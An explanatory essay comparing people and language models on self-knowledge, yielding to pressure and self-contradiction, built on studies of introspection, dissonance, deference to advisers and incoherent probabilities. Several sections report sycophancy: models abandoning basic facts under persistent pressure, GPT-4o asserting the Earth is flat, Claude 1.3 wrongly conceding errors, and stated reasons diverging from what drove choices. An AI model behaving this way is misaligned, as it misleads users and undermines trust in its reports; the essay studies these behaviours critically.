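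The researchers estimated the real weights from people's choices. If someone nearly always takes the bigger home, however bad the kitchen, size must carry a lot of weight. The correlation between each person's reported weights and the estimated ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. For homes, 147 specialists in decision-making had predicted an average of 0.44, and only three of them had predicted 0.80 or more.

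This was easy for about half of the people choosing homes, because they relied on a single feature and only had to name it. Without them and the 15% who did the same with films, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People also estimated their own weights more accurately than outsiders did, which Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't predict. Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that person's weights. The outsiders' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their choices that outsiders didn't learn from seeing them.

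People may have relied on what they already knew about themselves rather than on introspection. For example, a man who has always hated small homes could report that size mattered without observing himself choose. But if people were relying on such knowledge, those with more experience of choosing homes or films would probably have been more accurate, and they were not.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had relied on only one or counted several equally. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Older studies may have found so little self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features in proportion to their importance, which was true of only 40% of these participants.

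These results don't refute the stockings study. Morris and colleagues put the relevant features in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone could accurately report how much she cared about kitchens and traffic without knowing that she favored whichever home was on the left.

### What models say they weighed

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences and then asked the models about them. Adam Morris, who led the study of people, also worked on this one. The researchers invented 100 shoppers with familiar names, each choosing between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, including size and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

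GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received extra training on 50 choices by each shopper, but were never shown how heavily the shopper weighed each feature. The models' new choices showed that they had learned these weights well. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature when choosing as one of the shoppers, such as Macbeth. The reported weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

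The models couldn't have worked out the weights by common sense, because the weights were random. Versions without the extra training scored only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their past choices, because none were in the context window. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also train it to say that it likes low ceilings, without one depending on the other.

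The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new shoppers whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This last result is harder to interpret because common sense could again improve the reports. A model might choose cheap cereal for Jean Valjean and report that price matters because both fit the character, without any access to how it made the choice.

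Knowing one's general priorities isn't the same as knowing what settled a particular decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and name the feature that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four features. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), safety and durability. From 400 problems of each type, the researchers estimated how much each feature counted in a model's choices, using the formula

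logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β × d

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d is how many steps better A is on a feature, and β is how much that feature counts. Any general lean towards A goes into β₀.

Suppose β is 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is two steps better on efficacy and one step better on adherence, but two steps worse on safety, and the drugs are equally durable. The total is 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes the most towards choosing A, so it is the inferred driver. If the model picks A but its stated main reason is adherence, that reason doesn't match the inferred driver.

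On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices made by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. The feature that a model named matched the feature inferred to have driven its choice 61.0% of the time. Reasoning before answering raised this rate for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen but lowered it for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict.

The 61.0% probably makes the models look worse than they were. The inferred driver always favors the option that the formula predicts, so when a model chooses the other option and names something good about it, the named feature can't match the driver. If none of the wrongly predicted choices matched, the named feature matched in about 76% of the correctly predicted ones (0.610/0.804).

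Many of the other mismatches occurred when two features contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni also calculated the driver from the option the model actually chose. The model named something other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one feature stood out most.

Some of the mismatches were real errors, however. In 314 cases where the named feature and the driver differed, the researchers removed one or the other from the description and asked again. Removing the driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named feature changed it 36.0% of the time. The stated reasons had some bearing on the choice, but the formula was better at identifying what mattered.

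### Can people's and models' scores be compared?

| | People | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | GPT-5-mini and three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they reported | Weights of nine features | Weights of five features | The most important of four features |
| When they reported it | After making 100 choices | Without seeing any choices | Together with each choice |
| Agreement with their choices | Correlations of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 | 0.54 and 0.50, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 with training | 61.0% matched |
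| Could someone else have guessed? | Observers did worse | Models without the preferences did much worse | Not tested |

Plunkett and colleagues say that their trained models were about as accurate as people, whose best result they give as about 0.80, but the comparison is rough. One of Morris's studies found a higher figure for people, 0.86. His figures also average separate correlations for each person, while the model figures pool 500 features from 100 shoppers. People had just made the choices they were describing, whereas the models had made no such choices. However, the models had been trained on correct answers, while people were not given any.

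The last column can't show whether models' accounts of their own choices are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Most people would guess that efficacy matters in choosing a drug, and a model could name it for the same reason. Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, and the models named it in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. That rules out random naming, but common sense could also explain why the models rarely named the packaging. To rule that out, Freedman and Toni could have asked a second model to guess what drove the first model's choices by looking at them, as Morris's observers did for people.

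Practice might help people as well. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes teaching people to attend to their own thinking and then checking whether their reports become more accurate. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but rarely give this as a reason. One test would be whether they start to mention familiarity after the training, which would mean they had learned to notice an influence of the kind that the shoppers missed.

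## Do people or models give way more easily under pressure?

Suppose a woman tells her friends that a film was dull, and they all say they loved it. She may come round to their view, or she may defend her own more firmly because she has already said it aloud. People who meet disagreement feel pressure both to agree with others and to stand by what they have already said.

Models show both tendencies too. People go along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. In one set of tests, models from 2025 and early 2026 all abandoned basic facts at some point in long, hostile conversations, though the later models held out longer. None of these experiments put people and models under the same pressure, so they don't show whether people or models give way more easily.

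### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the main experiment, each participant sat with a group of actors who gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, and about three-quarters of them gave in at least once.

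Many of these people had not changed their minds. Some told Asch afterwards that they had doubted their own eyesight, but others knew the group was wrong and didn't want to stand out. Participants who could write their answers privately went along with the group much less often.

Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people and got almost the same result, with participants giving the wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying participants for correct answers lowered this to 25%. When the group gave political opinions instead of judging lines, participants went along with them 38% of the time.

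Agreeing with a group can be reasonable. If five people with normal eyesight all see a line differently from you, you may be the one who is wrong. A group's disagreement is a weaker reason to change a political opinion, because five strangers' views on a policy are weak evidence of whether it is good.

### Paid to lie, free to write

People can also change their opinions to fit what they themselves have said. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average was −0.45 for students who had told no lie, −0.05 for those paid $20, and 1.35 for those paid $1.

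Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A student who lied for $20 can justify the lie by the money, but $1 is too little to justify it, so a student who got $1 can ease the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were fun after all. In this method, which psychologists call induced compliance, the experimenter gets people to act against their own attitude and then checks whether the attitude has changed.

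Later experiments varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenter reminds some of them that taking part is voluntary and just tells the others to write. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

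Many of the experiments that supported this were small. One from 1983, by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, had ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the essays were in favor of higher tuition fees, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic.

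Students who were free to refuse did not differ significantly in attitude from those who were simply told to write the essay. However, students who freely argued for the policy did differ in attitude from those who wrote the neutral essay. So writing the essay probably did change opinions, but the replication did not support the idea that people must feel they chose to write it for their opinions to change.

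The remaining effect may occur without dissonance. Someone who spends several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one convincing. Defenders of the theory can reply that the students who were told to write also argued against their own views, so they may have felt some dissonance too. Vaidis and colleagues accept this, which is why they added the neutral essay.

In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) answers other psychologists' comments on the replication and concludes that the method's reliability is in serious doubt. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies.

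### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried induced compliance on GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he was, and told it to ignore the essay and give its true view.

The larger of two experiments had 900 runs. Half of the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The other half said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table shows the average rating of Putin in standard deviations, where zero is the average of all the runs.

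| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Ratings after the two Putin essays differed by 1.76 when the model had no choice and by 2.32 when it had one, so about three-quarters of the effect appeared without any choice. Choice added 0.29 to the shift in Putin's favor and 0.27 to the shift against him, after subtracting the slight rise in ratings that it also produced after the essay on statistics. Without that subtraction, choice appears to matter more for the essays in his favor.

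Better essays don't seem to explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were, and accounting for these ratings barely changed the result. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

Lehr and colleagues emphasise that the effects were far larger than those in experiments on people. This comparison is misleading because it measures effects in standard deviations, which depend on how much respondents differ from one another. Separate runs of one model usually give similar ratings, while a group of people may include both Putin's admirers and his opponents, so the same shift in points looks much larger in the model. The shift was still considerable in points. The Harvard Gazette reports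 that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

Dissonance also explains the results poorly. It should arise when someone argues against their own view, but GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved about equally far whether it wrote an essay for or against him. Unless the model was neutral about Putin, one of those essays must have matched the view it already held.

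In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) offer a simpler explanation: any text in the context window affects what a model writes next. They repeated the first of Lehr's experiments, but in some runs the user supplied the finished essay. The ratings still moved towards the essay, so the shift didn't depend on the model having written it. People who read a glowing article about a politician may also think better of him for a while, without needing to justify themselves.

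This criticism doesn't explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment that tested it. They point out that small changes in a prompt often have large and puzzling effects on models, so the words about choosing freely may have had that kind of effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny attributing feelings to the model and say that new data refute the critics' evidence.

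A replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no significant effect of choice among more than 3,600 students who wrote essays against their own interests, although *Kernels of Selfhood* presents the effect as something GPT-4o shares with people. Psychology textbooks have described the effect as a fact for decades, and GPT-4o may have learned it from them. In that case, the model would be reproducing what people have written about human behavior, which may be wrong.

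### Hiding a model's first answer

Cummins and colleagues showed that GPT-4o's ratings follow an essay whoever wrote it. With short factual answers, however, it does matter whose answer the model sees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by hiding a model's own answer from it. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The experiment had four steps:

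1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a town, and the researchers read its confidence from the probability it gave each answer.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
3. The same prompt gave the answer of another model, along with how often that model was right, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was invented, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or say nothing.
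4. The model gave its final answer.

The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown. When the first answer was shown and the adviser gave no advice, the model never changed its answer. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave the model no new information about the town.

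This bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The model moved away from that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, not a significant difference. Seeing an answer therefore doesn't explain the bias by itself, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors an answer because the answer is its own.

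The model gave weight to its own answer and ignored one from another source, whereas a careful reasoner would do the opposite. If you work out a sum and later find your own result, you learn little from it that you couldn't work out again. A friend's result is better evidence, because your friend may not have made the same mistake.

People have a similar bias. In an experiment by Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon (2007), people judged which side of a line moving dots were drifting towards, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had chosen. Linda Henkel and Mara Mather (2007) found that people remember more good features of the option they think they chose, even when an experimenter has misled them about which one it was. Believing that they made a choice may be enough to produce the bias in people, as it seems to be in the model.

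### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment showed that the model was too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

It should therefore keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, its confidence would drop to about 37%, and it would switch. Gemma gave agreeing advice almost exactly the right weight.

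With two possible answers, the model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how confident Gemma had to be to keep its hidden answer at least half the time.

| How often the adviser is right | Confidence needed to keep an answer | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

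The prompt listed one adviser's accuracy as 50%, which is no better than a coin flip. Gemma still usually gave way to this adviser unless it was at least 77% sure of its own answer.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. But they argue that sycophancy alone would also make a model give too much weight to agreement, which Gemma hardly did. Gemma's deference also depended on its confidence. Other models, including GPT-4o, showed the same two biases, although they couldn't test whether the reasoning model o1-preview gave too much weight to opposing advice. All of these models were old by 2026.

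People tend to give advice too little weight. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer (1997) found that people typically moved their estimates only 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's. However, these people knew their first estimates, so the better comparison is with a model that can see its first answer. When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden, and its confidence in that answer was about 9 points too high. The two biases partly cancelled out, leaving the model somewhat biased towards its first answer, as people are.

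### Siding with the user

Models may give way even more readily when the disagreement comes from the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that an early Anthropic model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. They traced such sycophancy partly to training, because human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The models in Wu's experiment also usually switched when told that the response they had rejected was much better.

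Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to ignore the user's opinion or to imagine not knowing it. Neither instruction made the models answer as they did when they had never seen the opinion. People have the same difficulty. For example, someone who knows how an election turned out can't easily recall how uncertain it once seemed.

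Unlike a person, a model can counter this pressure by putting the question to a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the user's opinion. Christian and Mazor found that seeing the copy's answer greatly reduced sycophancy. In a minority of cases, the model still sided with the user, which can't be explained by a lack of information about how it would have answered without the user's opinion.

Models have more chances to give way in longer conversations. Jiseung Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how soon 17 models abandoned a position when a user kept pushing, and found that larger models and reasoning models resisted better. Models' beliefs can also drift without pressure in any particular direction. Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) reported a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussing moral dilemmas and safety. Some of this shift may be a reasonable response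 to arguments, since people also change their minds when they talk through a hard moral question.

### Five facts that should be safe

A conversation about the shape of the Earth is different, because nothing said in it should change anyone's mind. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to five basic facts:

- The Earth is round.
- People have landed on the Moon.
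- Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is true.
- Two plus two is four.

They chose these facts because much else depends on them. If two plus two were five, for example, every shop receipt would be wrong. If people hold such core beliefs, they should reject an argument against one even when they can't say what is wrong with the argument. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics this way in 1939, when he held up his hands and said he was surer of having them than of anything in the sceptics' arguments.

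The researchers pressured the models by appealing to trust and raising general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but offered no evidence against the facts. Eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, firmly rejected the false claims at first. All of them eventually gave way, usually within three to eight turns.

In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some resisted the personal appeals that had worked on the earlier models and pointed out faulty assumptions in what the user said. But all eight eventually gave way, usually after conceding a general point about the limits of their knowledge and then applying it to the fact in question.

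Sokol and colleagues' way of counting may make the models look weaker than they are. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so at least once. A model with a 10% chance of giving way independently in each run would do so at least once in five runs 41% of the time. They don't report how often each model gave way, so their results show that a model can give way but not how likely it is to do so.

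The researchers also counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgement. Someone can admit that they can't strictly prove the Earth is round without believing that it's flat. But some models went much further. GPT-4o said outright that the Earth was flat and described how the horizon would look.

These statements may not show what the model would say elsewhere. Asch's participants showed that people can say something they don't believe. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to accept the claim just for the sake of argument and excluded answers that openly did so, but they acknowledge that a model might still have been playing along. A new conversation would also start without this pressure.

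Sokol and colleagues did not test people, but they predict that people facing the same arguments would more often say "I can't answer that, but I still believe it". They note that no model did this at the point where it gave way, but this is true almost by definition, because a model that kept its belief would not have counted as giving way. Their prediction is plausible for the belief that two plus two is four, but less certain for the Moon landings, which some people already doubt.

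It is also unclear why the newer models were firmer. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic has tested its models for sycophancy in long conversations. Sokol and colleagues point out that a model could learn to resist familiar kinds of pressure and still give way to new ones.

### When holding firm is a fault

People sometimes hold firm for bad reasons. Festinger's example of dissonance was a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. The smoker may keep smoking and question the research, or think of a grandmother who smoked until she was 90. He still believes that smoking is safe enough, but only because he judges the evidence by whether he likes its conclusion.

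Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) found this kind of reasoning in students with strong views on the death penalty. The students read two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study on their own side was better done, and both said they came away more convinced of their original view. A model that changes its answer too readily would not have this fault.

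People are less stubborn than some famous examples suggest. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that a small group that had expected a great flood sought converts more eagerly after it never came. Thomas Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the predicted date, and that its members soon gave up their belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave specific evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

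Those people changed their minds because of evidence, while Sokol's models did so without any. Counting how often a respondent gives way can't distinguish these cases. A better test is to challenge right and wrong answers alike and check whether the respondent gives up the wrong ones more often.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a simple version of this test to check that Gemma wasn't just copying its earlier answer. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time. It could usually tell a mistake from a correct answer, even when the mistake appeared to be its own. Models can be worse at this on harder questions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be in the tests by Pal and colleagues.

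## Do the same causes produce contradictions in people and in models?

People and models contradict themselves in some of the same ways, but the causes may be different.

According to the main theories of human inconsistency, people often form an answer on the spot from the few things that come to mind. Models also produce each answer afresh. Experiments have shown that chance and the contents of the context window make their answers vary, but how much their training contributes is far less certain.

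### Answers from the top of the head

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have no ready-made opinion on the questions interviewers ask. They have often conflicting considerations, such as arguments, memories and bits of news. When asked a question, they recall a few of these and give the answer that those few favor on balance.

Suppose a man knows ten things about a plan for a new airport, six in its favor and four against. Each time he is asked about it, three come to mind at random, and he goes with the majority. He will support the plan 67% of the time, and his answers in two interviews will match only 56% of the time. A neighbor with nine considerations in favor and one against would support it every time, because at least two of the three that came to mind would be in favor.

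The theory also explains why the wording and order of questions affect people's answers. If the previous question was about aircraft noise, one of the man's objections is already on his mind, and chance determines only the two other considerations he thinks of. He will then support the plan only 42% of the time.

On this view, the man has no fixed opinion, but the balance of six to four is stable. That would explain why averages of many answers are steadier than single answers. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) reports that questions which raised particular considerations changed people's support for policies in two of four areas. Such questions should also make answers more stable, since they bring the same considerations to mind each time, but the evidence for this was only modest.

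### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. His evidence includes the students who chose a safe bet but put a higher price on a risky one. One explanation is that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little. Both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. Someone who starts from the safe bet's $4 prize hardly needs to adjust it, while someone who starts from the risky bet's $16 might stop at $8. People choosing between the bets don't need to name an amount, so they may focus more on the chance of winning.

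Random recall alone can't explain why the students' reversals went mostly one way, which suggests that the method of asking caused them.

Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if the way people are asked can change their order. Preferences may exist for some choices and not others. Nearly everyone would prefer $100 to $1 however they were asked, but few people have a settled preference between two unfamiliar bets of almost equal value.

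### A few imagined cases

People's probabilities may be incoherent for a similar reason. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people estimate how likely something is by remembering or imagining a few cases and counting how often it happens. They then move the result towards 50%:

estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of cases, x is the number in which the event happens, and β sets how strongly the estimate moves towards 50%. The adjustment makes sense when N is small. If you toss an unfamiliar coin three times and get three heads, you shouldn't conclude that it always lands heads. With a β of 1, your estimate would be 80%.

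Suppose a woman believes, coherently, that tomorrow has a 40% chance of being cold and a 30% chance of being both cold and windy. When asked about either chance, she imagines five new possible days and counts how many fit. About 25% of the time, she will count more cold and windy days than cold days, and so commit the conjunction fallacy. If she imagined 100 days for each question, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

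Errors like these cancel out over many questions, but the adjustment towards 50% does not. Suppose she also believes there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will be windy but not cold, so the chance of cold or wind is 60%. With five imagined days and a β of 1, her average estimates will be 3/7 for cold, 2/7 for windy but not cold, and 4/7 for cold or windy. The first two add up to 5/7, when they should add up to the third. Zhu and colleagues argue that people give up some coherence in this way to make their estimates more accurate.

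The theory also predicts that repeated estimates will vary most for events with a chance near 50%, and people's estimates do. In the example, her estimates would typically vary by 16 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and by 10 points for one with a 10% chance.

Chance alone can't explain why most students committed the conjunction fallacy about Linda. If people imagined the same number of cases for both descriptions of her, they would rate the less likely one higher less than half the time. Zhu and colleagues' theory can produce higher rates of the fallacy if people imagine fewer cases for the more complicated description, because their estimate of its probability then moves further towards 50%.

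Nobody can observe these imagined cases, so researchers infer N and β from people's answers. A rival theory, in which people sometimes misread the cases they recall, predicts very similar average answers.

### The same pattern in older models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. For each of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, they asked the models how likely each event was and how likely combinations of the two were. They then combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero if the probabilities are coherent.

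The table gives three sums of this kind, where P means "the probability of". The second column shows the average result for someone who imagines five cases and has a β of 1.

| Sum that should be zero | Five imagined cases | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2/7 | 1 |

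In earlier data from people, sums that added as many probabilities as they subtracted averaged close to zero. Sums that added one more than they subtracted averaged above zero, and those that added two more averaged about twice as far above it. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models' averages were closer to zero. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times, the models' answers also varied most for probabilities near 50%.

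This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause. As the last column shows, a respondent who answers 50% to everything produces the same pattern without imagining any cases. Anything that moves answers towards the middle will produce it, including imagining only a few cases or habitually writing cautious numbers.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the cause is training models to predict the next word. They argue that this amounts to inferring what process produced the text, and that the inference combines the evidence in the prompt with prior expectations, as people do in the Bayesian sampler. They present this as a conjecture, which assumes that word order doesn't matter. They concede that this assumption may not strictly hold, and they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

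Chance also enters at different points. For the woman, it affects which days she imagines before she works out her estimate. For a model that replies with only a number, it enters at the end, when the software picks the reply.

### Newer models err in different directions

The strongest models of 2026 are much more coherent, at least on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models problems with a hidden cause. In one, a newspaper with a patchy record reports that a factory will stay open. The correct probability that the newspaper is a careful one is 26%. The factory has an 11% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is

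0.26 × 0.11 + 0.74 × 0.37 = 30%

or 31% before rounding the inputs. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's overall answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, it was equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%.

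Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate differences that change with the wording from those that persist. The differences for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were the same size on average. GLM's varied around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would remove much of the difference. A large part of Gemini's stayed the same, so chance can't be its only cause.

On claims made up of several parts, Haiku's persistent errors tended to make the overall probability higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini's tended to make it lower. A shared bias would probably push both the same way, so Potash suspects the errors come from how each company trained its model. The study can't confirm this because it only compared finished models. It also included no people and used a different rule from Zhu and Griffiths, so it doesn't show whether the human pattern has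 disappeared. But GPT-5's errors about the 2020 election also followed a different pattern from people's.

### Chance in the choice of words

Researchers can test the effect of chance directly by changing only a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. When Bang and colleagues lowered it, their simulated voters repeated their answers much more often. Chance in word choice is therefore an established cause of contradictions in models.

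Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation in practice. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) reports a test that ran 396 combinations of model, language and yes/no question three times each at that setting. Only 83.6% produced the same yes or no every time, although some of the others failed because a reply was unclear. One likely reason for the variation is that computers round numbers as they add them up, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the answer.

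Chance can also change what a model concludes when it reasons before answering, because each word it writes affects the ones that follow. Smolin and Wilder questioned copies of a model that shared the beginning of a chain of thought and found that a model's belief can change considerably as it reasons. This is a little like Zaller and Feldman's account. A model that happens to write about aircraft noise first may end up opposing the airport, just as the man might if noise came to mind first.

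### Many authors and two invented currencies

A model learns from the writing of millions of people who disagree. To predict text well, it has to continue an astrologer's column as an astrologer would and an astronomy textbook as an astronomer would. The same model could therefore express different views depending on which kind of text the prompt resembles more.

Disagreement among the writers of a model's training texts is a plausible cause of the model's contradictions, but this remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training two models on texts that differ only in how much their writers disagree, then comparing how often each model contradicts itself.

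Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a narrower idea, which is that models copy preferences described in their prompts. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that had exactly the same value. The prompt said that people treated the two differently and gave examples, such as people preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In other runs, the preference went the other way. The models then chose between two options:

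- a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances;
- a guaranteed 10, 8 or 5 units of one of the currencies.

When the guaranteed amount was 10, the choice of currency cost nothing, and 37.5% of runs took the guaranteed amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When it was 5, taking the popular currency meant giving up half the money, and 17.0% of runs still did so.

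A second experiment reversed the numbers, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who likes money would choose the 12, so this choice isn't evidence of which currency people like. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's replies always treated the examples as evidence that people preferred Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but the prompt still included the statement that people treated the currencies differently. That statement would have been odd if people had taken the larger amount each time, so a reader might reasonably conclude that people preferred Tenits. Popularity can also be a good reason to want a currency, since shops may be more willing to accept it.

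Two further experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The models became more loss-averse after reading about a study in which people were loss-averse. Whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference, although a careful reader would have given the smaller one less weight.

The models also received summaries of real research. Without one, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This rose to 1.79 after a summary that reported strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 after one that reported almost none. The same summaries moved Qwen much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may just have been following it.

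These experiments show how a model can favor Tenits in one conversation and Tanas in another without any change to its weights. They don't show that models copied their biases from their training data, because the preferences were in the prompt. Both models were old by 2026. No people took the test, so people might have followed the crowd just as readily.

### Training on human ratings

Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes reward agreement. A model trained on such ratings may learn to tell each user what they want to hear, and it would then contradict itself whenever two users disagreed. Proving that this causes contradictions would require training the same model with and without such ratings.

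*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) comes closest to this comparison. It reports that Mistral 7B was equally coherent before and after training to follow instructions. However, developers can do that training with example answers and no ratings. The test also used factual questions, with no user to please.

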